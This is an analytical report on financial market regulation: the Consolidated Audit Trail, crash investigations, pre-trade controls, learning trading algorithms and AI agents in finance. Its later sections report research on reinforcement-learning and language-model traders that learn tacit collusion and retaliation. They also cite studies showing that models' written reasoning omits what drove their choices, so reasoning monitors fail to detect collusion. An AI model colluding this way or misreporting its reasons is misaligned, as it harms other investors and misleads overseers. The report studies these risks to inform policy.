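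*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds American evidence. In its model, investors fear being stuck with shares during a halt, so prices must fall further to attract buyers. The model's predictions matched E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This is hard to separate from ordinary panic, since a market near a halt has already fallen a long way. Still, the two studies together make the magnet effect likely enough that regulators should design for it.

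China's circuit breaker first halted trading after a 5% move, in a market that often moved that much. BOFIT noted that the same breaker would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. The second threshold, only two percentage points further on, would end trading for the day, so investors had a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. The American thresholds are further apart. Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, told Vereckey that a country with a more volatile market should set wider limits, as a broker should for a share that trades in large quantities.

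Chen also doubted that price alone should decide when to halt trading. He saw no obvious signs that the American market had stopped working in March 2020, when prices were responding to a pandemic, and thought it would probably have kept working without the halts. He suggested looking for direct evidence of disorder instead. The CME's Stop Logic, which responds to waiting stop orders, did something like this in May 2010, and its pause lasted only five seconds, so investors had little reason to fear being locked in. This kind of trigger requires more knowledge of the order book than one based on a percentage fall, but it doesn't require any knowledge of the algorithms behind the orders.

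## Can regulators now explain a crash, and did the rules make markets safer?

American regulators can now follow an order for shares or options from broker to broker, which they could not do in 2010. Better records make it easier to work out what happened in a crash, but investigators still seldom find a single cause. The evidence that the rules made markets safer is weaker. One careful study found that an American rule made shares cheaper to trade, but nobody has shown that the rules of the 2010s reduced the number of serious accidents.

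### One record of every order

Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a single database of orders in American shares and options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes how it works. Exchanges and brokers report when an order starts, where they send it, who receives it, and whether somebody changes, cancels or fills it. The company that runs the database links these reports into a chain. Suppose a fund orders 10,000 shares, its broker passes 4,000 to a second broker, and that broker sends 500 to Nasdaq. An investigator who notices the 500 shares on Nasdaq can trace them back to the fund's order.

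The database also gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. The chains and codes address the duplicate orders and inconsistent customer names that hampered SEC staff in 2010.

The Consolidated Audit Trail took more than a decade to build. The SEC adopted the rule requiring it in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's lobby group, told the SEC that regulators should also protect the data using the latest security standards.

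The CAT also cost more than planned. In 2016 the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. They budgeted about $156 million for 2026, after they and the SEC took steps to save money. Much of the increase over the 2016 estimate came from the volume of data, since the original plan allowed for 14.6 trillion records a year and the database took in 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget works out at about $1.60 per million records, compared with $3.80 in the plan.

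The original design also caused a separate dispute over privacy, because it would have put the personal details of everyone who traded shares into one database. The SEC removed these details in stages. In 2020 it exempted the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. It extended the exemption to Americans' names, addresses and years of birth in February 2025, and in January 2026 it let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. Investigators can still follow one customer's code across the market, but they must ask a broker for the name behind it. This should matter little for explaining a crash, since the sequence of orders is the same whoever placed them, but it would slow down a prosecution.

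Opponents also went to court. One lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In 2025 the American Securities Association won a federal appeals court ruling that struck down the SEC's order on how to pay for the database, and by March 2026 it was in court over the funding again.

In August 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency would rescind the 2012 rule and change how the database is funded, as Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*. The SEC issued its proposal on 20 November. Under it, the SEC would take over the database from 29 exchanges and associations, and Congress would pay for it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data as before, directly to the SEC or a company it appoints. SIFMA, Nasdaq and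 Citadel were among those that had supported funding by Congress. Such funding would end the argument over which firms pay, but the database would then depend on Congress's budget decisions. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, which is a wide margin in these markets. Suppose one broker's records show a large sell order, and another's show a buyer cancelling an order 60 milliseconds later. If each clock can be wrong by 50 milliseconds in either direction, the buyer could have cancelled as much as 40 milliseconds before the sell order. Linking the reports establishes the sequence of events within one order's chain, but it doesn't help here because the two orders are unrelated. Investigators can be more confident of the sequence when both orders reached the same exchange, because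 a single clock timed them.

A larger gap is that the CAT does not cover futures. In the crash of 6 May 2010, buyers disappeared from the E-mini futures market first, so investigators of a similar crash would still have to combine the SEC's records with the futures exchange's.

### Three crashes after 2010

Official accounts of three later crashes show how much depends on the market. None of the investigators had the CAT.

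| Crash | Time until the official account | Records | Finding on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and futures, 6 May 2010 | Almost five months | Full futures order book, partial records for shares | A large sale in a nervous market, still disputed |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Almost nine months | Order books and trades from the main electronic markets | No single cause |
| US shares, 24 August 2015 | Four months | Exchange data | Describes the events without settling on a cause |
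| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Three months | Partial records from many trading platforms | Several factors together |

On 15 October 2014 the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., with no news to explain it. Five American authorities published a joint report the following July. They had detailed order and trading data from the main electronic platforms for government bonds and from the futures exchange, and could tell what kinds of firm had traded. They found that the quantity on offer had shrunk before the sharpest move, that banks had pulled back, and that principal trading firms had kept trading and accounted for a larger share of the volume, but they found no single cause. The report took longer than the one on the 2010 share crash, although the records were much better.

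Regulators can see from the records which firms bought and which withdrew. To say what caused a crash, they would also need to know how far the price would have moved if one of those firms had behaved differently, and the records don't show that. Several changes that each look minor in the records can also combine to cause a crash.

The crash of 24 August 2015 followed steep falls in Chinese shares. Many American shares opened far below their previous close, and some exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, briefly traded well below the value of their holdings. The "limit up-limit down" price bands triggered trading halts meant to calm the market. Bryan Harkins of the exchange operator Bats counted 1,529 halts, according to Markets Media, while SEC staff counted 1,278 in 471 shares and funds. The halts probably made some of the funds' prices worse, because traders could not easily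 tell what a fund was worth without prices for the shares inside it.

This investigation was useful even though it found no single cause. The exchanges planned to end the periods when shares traded without price bands, reduce the number of pauses and standardise how trading restarts. They could make these changes without knowing who or what had started the selling.

Sterling fell by about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, and soon recovered much of the loss. Currency trading has no central exchange, so no one had a complete record. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements used data from some platforms and interviews with traders. It pointed to light trading at that hour, selling by traders hedging options, and a pause in sterling futures on the CME. Some firms used the futures price as a guide and stopped quoting when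 it was unavailable. The committee's account is plausible, but because its records were partial, the committee could not determine how much each factor contributed.

The CAT covers only one of these three markets, the one for shares. Regulators are more likely to find a cause when a crash starts with a mistake inside one firm, as the European crash of May 2022 did. Even in that case, they explained the mistake better than the size of the fall.

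### What the ban on unfiltered access changed

The best evidence of a rule's effects comes from the last part of the Market Access Rule to take effect. From 30 November 2011, brokers had to check clients' orders against credit and capital thresholds before sending them to an exchange. In *Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity*, Chakrabarty, Jain, Shkilko and Sokolov compared trading in 120 American shares in the two months before and after that date, adjusting for each share's price, volatility and trading volume and for the general trend.

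The checks delayed orders, which drove out some strategies that relied on speed. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $30.01 and news then makes them worth $30.03. A fast trader who reaches the exchange first buys at the old price, and the market maker loses two cents a share. If a credit check delays the fast trader by a fraction of a millisecond, the market maker may have time to withdraw the offer. Market makers who expect fewer of these losses can offer better prices to everyone.

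The table's results come from the paper's Internet Appendix. The effective spread measures how far trade prices are from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. Price impact is the part of that spread the market maker loses because the midpoint then moves against it, and the realised spread is the part it keeps.

| Measure | Change after 30 November 2011 |
|---|---|
| Quotes per day | Down about 24% |
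| Trades per day | Down about 15% |
| Price impact after 15 seconds | Down 0.007 percentage points, about 16% of its average |
| Effective spread | Down 0.004 percentage points, about 6% of its average |
| Realised spread | No clear change |

The fall in the effective spread is worth about 40 cents on $10,000 of shares. Market makers kept roughly as much per trade as before, so investors got the benefit. Themis Trading's *More Academic Evidence That High Quote Rates Hurt Market Quality* (2013) reports that an earlier draft put the fall at 9.6%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

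The four economists also tested the explanation directly. The share of trades that hit a new quote between 100 and 200 microseconds after it appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share that took more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers on Nasdaq changed or canceled more of their quotes within a few milliseconds of a trade on another exchange. Both results fit the idea that the checks slowed the fastest traders.

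Something else could have changed at the end of 2011, so the researchers ran several comparisons. Price impact did not fall around 14 July 2011, when brokers had to start checking individual orders. It also did not fall around 30 November 2012, which rules out an ordinary year-end effect. The researchers then matched 80 of the American shares with Canadian ones that did not trade in the United States. Quotes per day fell by about 18,500 for the average American share and rose by about 3,400 for the average Canadian one. These tests make it likely that the rule caused the change.

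The SEC wanted to stop reckless orders, but this benefit came from the delay. Delaying every client's order by the same amount, without checking anything, might have improved prices just as much. The study also found that the gap between a share's highest and lowest price of the day narrowed by about 0.6 percentage points, the closest it comes to measuring safety. But a calmer average day is weak evidence about rare accidents, and Knight's router ran out of control eight months after the ban took full effect.

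The study also can't show whether the rule's paperwork helped. Brokers had to describe and review their controls from July 2011, and nobody would expect those documents to affect how quickly a market maker can withdraw an offer.

Evidence about Germany's high-frequency trading law of 2013 is thinner. Haferkorn and Zimmermann (2015), in *The German High-Frequency Trading Act*, studied its implications for market quality, again not for accidents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Evaluating Germany's Success in Regulating High-Frequency Trading* (2016), which discusses research by Nathan Coombs, the officials drafting the law had struggled most to tell whether traders were using algorithms to manipulate prices on purpose. The law's labels help investigators find the algorithm behind an order, so a fair test would be whether they now solve more cases or solve them faster, which a study of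 spreads would not measure.

### Counting small crashes and mistaken trades

Small crashes happen often enough for researchers to count them. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) counted the times a share's price moved more than 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over more than ten trades. In 100 heavily traded American shares, they found 526 such jumps, up or down, in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

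Much of that increase came from a single day, 28 January 2021, which had 492 jumps, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. The researchers attribute that surge to a short squeeze, in which rising prices force traders who had bet on a fall to buy. Without that day, the total for 2021 is 969, still 84% more than in 2014. The two samples have only 81 shares in common, and two years are too few to show a trend.

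Even a reliable trend would be a poor test of the rules. The American price band would normally stop a $30 share from falling below $28.50, but a 0.8% fall takes it only to $29.76. Many of the jumps also occurred just after the market opened or after it closed, when few orders were waiting. Henrichs and colleagues think cancelled orders probably leave gaps in the order book, so an ordinary market order can move the price a long way, whether a person or a program sends it.

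Older research supports part of this. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, traced at least 60% of these crashes mainly to large market orders and concluded that high-frequency trading was not the primary cause of most of them. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) found that most began with intermarket sweep orders, which trade on one exchange without first waiting for better prices on others. If large orders in thin markets are the usual trigger, a cap on order size should prevent some of these crashes, provided the firm sets it low enough for that share at that time of day.

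A more direct measure is the number of "clearly erroneous" trades, which brokers report to exchanges as mistakes. A FINRA official told an industry conference that these had fallen by 89% since the first half of 2008 and by 55% since the flash crash, according to The TRADE. He partly credited limit up-limit down and similar rules.

His figures suggest that most of the improvement came before the new rules. For every 100 such trades in the first half of 2008, there were 11 when he spoke. That was 55% fewer than at the time of the crash, so there were about 24 then. The number had fallen by about 76 before the rules and fell by about 13 after them. Brokers' and exchanges' technology may have been improving anyway. The rules could still have contributed, since the later fall was more than half of what remained, but FINRA had not published the data behind the figures. When SEC economists studied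 limit up-limit down itself, they found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

### Why the evidence on accidents is thin

Serious accidents are so rare that simply comparing the years before and after a rule can't reliably show whether it worked. Suppose a country averages one disaster like Knight's every five years, or two a decade. If accidents occur independently, there is a 41% chance of seeing one or none in a decade, even if nothing has become safer. A regulator that introduced a useless rule at the start of that decade could easily conclude that it had worked.

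Several rules also arrived at almost the same time, so a later fall in accidents would not show which of them had worked. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011) described how, in about a year, the United States began a trial of circuit breakers for single shares, restricted short selling in falling shares and adopted the Market Access Rule. Germany's law also introduced several new requirements together, and Budimir's *Implementing Germany's HFT Act* (2014) described the exchange operator Deutsche Börse's efforts to secure enough time for the transition. The Market Access Rule study avoided this problem because one provision started on a known date and should have affected trading immediately. A yearly self-assessment has no comparable date on which trading should change, and any benefit might take years to appear.

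Meanwhile, by the SEC's calculation, the median number of US options quotes in a day rose almost 28-fold, from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. If the number of mistaken orders had stayed the same, the rate of mistakes per quote would have fallen by about 96%, but investors would have suffered as many mistakes as before. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to judge safety by the rate of mistakes or the number. They also often lack suitable records. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2016), wrote that the market effects of high-frequency trading had been almost impossible to measure, largely because so little data was available.

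The most useful missing data is on near misses. The public normally doesn't hear about an absurd order that a hard block stops, but a block that fails may lead to a published enforcement case, so controls look worse than they are. Firms and regulators could correct this without revealing anyone's strategy by publishing anonymous totals of the mistaken orders that each type of control stopped and let through.

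Until they do, the case that the rules prevented disasters rests on individual accidents. In 2022, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the mistaken $444 billion basket, which shows that such controls can prevent enormous harm. But Citigroup might have had those controls without a rule requiring them, and the firms the FCA reviewed already had the main types of order limit before MiFID II took effect.

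## What can a firm explain when its algorithm learns?

When an algorithm learns to trade by trial and reward, its designers can state the goal, data and limits they gave it, but often cannot explain why it placed a particular order. They can usually explain the orders of a program that follows written rules. The fund company's program of May 2010, for example, sold at the pace it did because somebody had told it to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. A learning program develops its own rule from experience, and that rule may harm other investors without anyone having planned it.

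### How a program learns to trade

Q-learning is one of the simplest methods. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used it to simulate traders who know what an asset is worth and try to profit from that knowledge. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, and goes through the same steps each period:

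1. It looks up the current situation, which consists of the last price, the asset's last value and its value now.
2. It usually picks the order size with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to gain experience.
3. It trades and receives a profit or loss.
4. It adjusts the estimate for the order it chose.

With the settings in the paper, the adjustment is:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

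Suppose the old estimate is 2,000, the order earns 150, and the best estimate in the next situation is also 2,000. The new estimate is 2,000.5. The program makes millions of these small corrections while its random experiments become rarer.

The finished table has 46,500 estimates, one for each combination of 3,100 situations and 15 order sizes. The designers can read any of them and truthfully say, for example, that the program bought 300 shares because 300 had the highest estimate. That doesn't explain much, because the estimate depends on a long history of trades against other programs that were also learning. More advanced systems replace the table with a neural network, whose numbers don't correspond to particular situations.

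A firm can also mix the two approaches. For example, it can use a neural network to predict the next price and write a rule that buys when the prediction is more than two cents above the market price. The firm can then explain everything about a trade except why the network made its prediction.

### How common learning systems are, and what ESMA expects

The SEC has approved an order type on Nasdaq that uses reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning. Dou and colleagues add that hedge funds often train such systems in simulated markets before letting them trade. The share of trading that involves these systems is harder to establish. ESMA's February 2026 announcement referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading but gave no figures. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) cites a survey in which 63% of financial firms had deployed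 generative AI, but that figure covers all of finance and would include a bank that uses a chatbot to summarise documents.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, as ESMA acknowledges in its 2026 briefing. ESMA derives its expectations from two existing duties. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA concludes from this that the algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to "adequately explain how AI impacts their algorithms' decision-making". Firms must also carry out a yearly self-assessment, and ESMA says national regulators should check how firms take AI into account in it.

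ESMA does not define "explainable" in this passage. Since it relies on the duty of general understanding, it probably doesn't expect a reason for each order. A firm with the mixed system above could meet that standard by describing what the network predicts and how the rule uses the prediction. A firm whose network chooses the orders can explain less. It could tell its compliance staff that the program is designed to make a profit and uses recent prices, but that is true of almost any trading program and wouldn't help them recognise unusual behaviour.

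The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its list of high-risk uses, which carry the strictest duties, does not include algorithmic trading, although the list is reviewed yearly. A trading system that deals directly with people may have to meet the Act's transparency requirements. Otherwise, duties to explain AI trading come mainly from rules that legislators wrote with fixed algorithms in mind. Kurshan and colleagues similarly criticize the American guidance on financial models for assuming that models are stable and that a firm can validate them once.

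### A cartel that nobody designed

These rules are hardest to apply when no one at any firm intended the harm. Dou and colleagues studied one example, in which competing programs learn to hold back as members of a cartel would.

In each period of the simulation, a new asset trades and then pays out its value. Two programs know that value in advance. They trade alongside "noise traders", who place random orders, and investors who don't know the value but buy more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders. The programs cannot communicate or see each other's orders, and nothing in their design refers to a rival.

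A simplified example shows how much they could gain. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than its usual price, each share bought raises the price by a tenth of a cent, and there are no random orders.

| | Shares bought by A | Shares bought by B | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 333 | 333 | $0.67 | $111 | $111 |
| Both hold back | 250 | 250 | $0.50 | $125 | $125 |
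| Only B holds back | 375 | 250 | $0.63 | $141 | $94 |

The two earn the most together when both hold back, but each can gain $16 at the other's expense by buying more. If cheating leads to competition in the next period, the cheat earns $14 less in that period than if both had held back. Two such periods would make cheating unprofitable. Economists call this return to competition punishment, whether or not anyone means to punish.

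The researchers measured how far the programs moved from competition towards a full cartel:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In a market with little random trading and many investors who don't know the asset's value, the average over 1,000 simulations was about 0.75, and the programs earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. Those investors bore the loss. Prices also contained less information about the asset's value, and the market became less liquid.

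In that market, the programs had learned to punish heavy trading. The researchers forced one program to trade more heavily for a single period. In the next period both programs traded heavily and earned less than usual, and soon afterwards they cut back again. They could detect heavy trading because they saw the last price, which moved unusually far when somebody traded heavily. When the researchers withheld the last price from the programs, the extra profit fell to zero.

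When there was a lot of random trading, the programs still earned too much but no longer reacted to a forced deviation. Dou and colleagues trace this to a bias in learning that they call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a large order earns $110 half the time and loses $90 otherwise, an average gain of $10, while a small order always earns $8. A program that loses $90 on its first large order switches to small ones and rarely tries again. One that gains $110 keeps placing large orders until it has a more accurate estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs end up trading too cautiously.

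### Would it happen in a real market?

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion", asking how there could be a secret agreement without any agreement. His objection is reasonable for the programs that trade cautiously because of a learning bias, since neither does anything to deter the other from trading more aggressively. But other investors lose money under either mechanism.

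In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) call trading collusive only when rivals' responses make cheating unprofitable. They retested Q-learning traders and found that the programs went 86% of the way to a cartel, yet a program forced to trade more heavily gained from it and its rival never reacted. When the programs could also learn from what other orders would have earned, the bias disappeared. With less random trading, rivals did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues found that punishment needs many investors who trade without knowing the asset's value. The market that Tran and Yu describe has no counterpart to these investors, so the two results may well be compatible.

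A more serious objection is that learning takes too long. The original simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second, 50 billion would take about 8,500 years of American trading days. At a thousand periods a second, they would still take more than eight years, during which the market would change completely. Firms can train programs faster in a simulation, but the simulation would have to include realistic rivals.

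Newer methods need much less training. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained pairs of neural networks to sell 100 units each of the same asset in ten steps. Each seller has an incentive to sell early, because the other's sales lower the price. After 400,000 training steps, a fiftieth as many as in the fastest case in the earlier study, both sellers in all ten pairs had lower costs than they would have under competition. They did this by selling less at the start.

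The researchers then made one seller begin with a larger sale that would have been profitable against a rival that did not react. The other seller began selling faster at the second step, and in every pair the first seller lost more from this than it had gained. But Koulouris and Campajola had removed almost all random price movement, so each network could infer its rival's trading from the price. In a busy market, thousands of other orders might hide that signal.

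Similarity between the programs also matters. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues gave all the traders the same algorithm and settings, and said that this helped collusion but wasn't necessary for it. They thought real firms might also end up with similar systems by building on the same underlying models. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a market can work well even if individual traders are naive, provided they make different mistakes, but that programs trained on similar data may all make the same mistake.

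Dou and colleagues went further, arguing that firms would avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them until nobody made much profit. This is less convincing, since each firm would have to pass up profits it could take from rivals today for the sake of the group. There is also some evidence that mixed systems collude less. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) paired a Q-learning program with a language model in a game where firms set prices. None of ten runs produced sustained collusion, whether or not the Q-learning program kept learning. Each run lasted only 1,000 rounds, so collusion might have appeared later.

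This evidence shows that a program can learn to punish a rival when its designers asked only for profit, though an outsider watching the selling game would see only two patient sellers. All of the evidence comes from simplified markets with a handful of participants, and none of it shows that trading firms' programs are colluding now.

### Liability when nobody intended the harm

Dou and colleagues argue that collusion between learning programs is largely beyond the reach of antitrust enforcement, which looks for evidence that competitors communicated or shared an intention. Intent can also be a problem in manipulation cases against a single firm. Sarao's offence was to place large orders he meant to cancel, and Athena's emails showed that it traded to move prices. If a program rewarded for profit learns to move prices in its favour by placing and cancelling large orders, there may be no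 such emails. The code would show how the program learned, but its designers may never have considered the tactic.

Legislators could make firms strictly liable for certain kinds of harm, even if the firm was careful and didn't intend the harm. Investigators would then not need emails or an explanation of the neural network. This could work for spoofing, where one firm's orders cause the harm, but the law would have to define the forbidden pattern precisely, because market makers also cancel many orders for good reasons, and intent normally distinguishes them from spoofers.

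Strict liability is much harder to apply to the simulated cartel. Each program buys 250 shares when it could have bought 333, and it would be odd to fine a firm for buying too little. The harm comes from the combination of two programs, and neither firm can inspect the other's. Firms might respond to strict liability by avoiding sensible, cautious strategies.

A duty to supervise would make a firm liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. This would not be new in trading cases, since the SEC needed to prove only negligence against Citadel Securities. A firm could reasonably be expected to watch for orders that its program repeatedly places and cancels just before trading in the opposite direction. But "reasonable" can be vague, as Allspaw complained after Knight's accident. A firm that monitors only its own orders would also see nothing wrong in the cartel case.

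Regulators could instead judge programs by their effects, such as unusually high profits or prices. Tran and Yu's experiments show why this is difficult. They trained small language models to set prices against different rivals, then paired each model with a copy of itself. One model had trained against a rival that copied its last price, another against a rival that often undercut it. In the main example, both pairs charged twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so nobody could have told them apart by price or profit. When the researchers forced a 10% price cut, the copy in the first pair did nothing, so the cut was profitable. In the second pair, the copy matched the cut in full, and the cut lost money.

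*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) adds that language models may trade above the competitive price even when they aren't cooperating, so a high price alone is weak evidence of collusion. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, even if investors pay too much either way. Limiting a program's memory could stop it from punishing rivals, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make the learning bias worse.

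The forced price cut is the most useful idea here because it could make a duty to supervise more concrete. A firm could copy its program into a test market, make a simulated rival trade more aggressively and see whether the program retaliates. To test competing firms' programs together, a regulator might have to obtain both, since neither firm would hand its program to the other. Tran and Yu acknowledge that testing a system nobody can copy would require a replica of its market or comparisons between similar markets, with less certain results. Even so, a supervisor would learn more from such a test than from asking the firm whether it had intended to collude.

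### Can explanation methods supply the reason?

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. If a program raises its order from 200 shares to 500, for example, the method might attribute 180 of the extra shares to a recent price rise and 120 to a shortage of sellers. This can show that the program relies on an input it shouldn't, but not why it learned to respond that way. For the programs that punished each other, attribution would probably show that the last price was important, which would be a useful clue. It would reveal much less about the programs that had learned to be too cautious, because their problem lies in orders they had stopped trying.

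Language models can write out their reasoning before they act, which looks much closer to the explanation a compliance officer wants. But the written reasons may leave out what drove the answer. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) cites 2025 experiments in which Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When reasoning models used the hints, their written reasoning mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time.

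A model can also make the opposite error and write about something it doesn't do. Tran and Yu compared models' notes with their behaviour after a forced price cut. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and it did match a rival's cut. Models with downloadable weights mentioned these subjects in up to 16% of responses but never retaliated. In the trading game, a small model, Qwen3-8B, could send its rival one message per period. It proposed acting together in between 79% and 84% of the messages but never made a threat, and the traders did not respond when a rival stopped cooperating. A regulator relying on these messages would have suspected a cartel that nobody was enforcing.

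Lee and Park tested whether reading a model's reasoning would reveal collusion. Nine language models set prices for 300 rounds in markets with two or three firms. The researchers extracted each model's claims about cause and effect, such as "my rival's price affects mine", and tested statistically which past prices and profits helped predict its next price. They separately compared the model's stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, with its pricing.

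In the three-firm market, GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of which rivals influenced it, but still kept prices above the competitive level. The most collusive model's reasoning misdescribed the factors behind its prices but openly included an intention to cooperate. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning is not enough by itself. Their subtitle's claim that monitoring "cannot detect" collusion seems too strong, because someone who read the most collusive model's reasoning would have had good grounds to investigate. Their statistical tests are also an imperfect guide to what influences a model, since prices can move together for several reasons.

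These experiments mostly concern price-setting games, and other models may describe themselves more accurately. For now, a firm should treat a model's stated reason as a lead to check against its behaviour, not as the explanation that ESMA asks for.

### Which of the five explanations still work?

Learning affects the five kinds of explanation very unequally.

| What the firm supplies | What it can still provide | What is missing or harder |
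|---|---|---|
| Description of the design | The reward, the inputs, the permitted orders and how it trained the program | The rule the program learned |
| Evidence of testing | Results for the trained version, including its response to forced deviations | Behaviour against rivals that the test left out |
| Description of the controls | Order limits, position limits and the kill switch | Knowing how large a legitimate order could be |
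| Records of activity | Orders, inputs and the version that was running | The reason for an order |
| A named person | Approval and responsibility | A full understanding of what they approve |

When an algorithm learns, the description of its design loses the most value as an explanation. Tran and Yu trained the same small model nine times against the rival that undercut it, changing only the random numbers used in training. Copies from four of the runs enforced high prices against each other, while copies from two others undercut each other into a price war. A firm could have given the same accurate description of the reward, the data and the training rival for all nine runs.

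The firm therefore needs to test and keep the trained program as well as the code that trained it. If it also saves the inputs to each decision, it can change one, such as the last price, and rerun the decision to see whether the order changes. The result is often a better explanation than the designers could give from memory.

Reproducing a decision is harder if the firm rents its model from a supplier. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market with the same random settings, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of cases, compared with 23% to 45% for models they reached through OpenAI's service. A firm that trades with a rented model can record the model's decisions but may not be able to make the model repeat them.

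## Which lessons carry over to AI agents that trade, buy and pay?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions itself, such as searching, buying or trading. The controls on algorithmic trading carry over best to agents whose actions all pass through a bank, broker or exchange that can refuse them. They carry over badly to agents on the open internet, where often no licensed firm is responsible and many actions have no price or quantity for a computer to check. In late 2026 most agents in finance still only help people make decisions, so regulators have some time to adapt the controls.

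### What the agents do now

The most detailed figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank ran with the FCA and published in October. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives the share of firms that use agents at each level of independence.

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
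| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one firm can use several kinds of agent. Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the Financial Times. The 2% is therefore about two firms. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions on its own. That policy presumably applies to newer AI systems, since conventional algorithms have long sent orders without a person approving each one.

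Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. She warned in June that this could change quickly. Many traders disagree, though they have an interest in being hard to replace. They expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while, as St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*. Relationships matter more for large trades that people negotiate than for shares on an exchange, where buyers and sellers usually don't know each other.

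Shopping agents are at a similar stage. In June, Breeden said that consumers and merchants had mainly used them for recommendations, and people still made the payments themselves. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants were working to automate payment too, so that someone could tell an agent to "refill my fridge". Business Quarter reported in November that some financial institutions had since restricted outside companies' automated access to customer accounts. Agents may therefore be able to choose purchases before banks allow them to pay.

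### Do regulators need new rules?

Financial rules mostly apply to an activity whatever technology a firm uses. Breeden questioned whether this would still be enough, because the rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and a person can't realistically approve every action an agent takes. She also raised the possibility of stopping or limiting trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

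The FCA has been more confident in its existing approach. *The Mills Review* (FCA, July 2026) advised against rushing to write rules and described the current focus on customer outcomes as the right basis. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in December 2025 that the FCA would apply its current rules on senior managers' responsibility and customers' interests, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

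In January 2026, Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee wrote that the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" was exposing the public to potentially serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Breeden rejected that description in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

The existing rules are a reasonable starting point for agents that a bank runs itself. The fines against Citigroup show that British regulators can punish a firm for weak controls without a rule about the particular mistake. The rules are weaker when a customer uses an agent made by a technology company. The bank did not choose or test that agent, and its maker may not hold a financial licence. If the agent buys the wrong thing, the customer, the maker, the shop and the bank can all blame each other. In November,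 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, listed liability and compensation among the unresolved questions.

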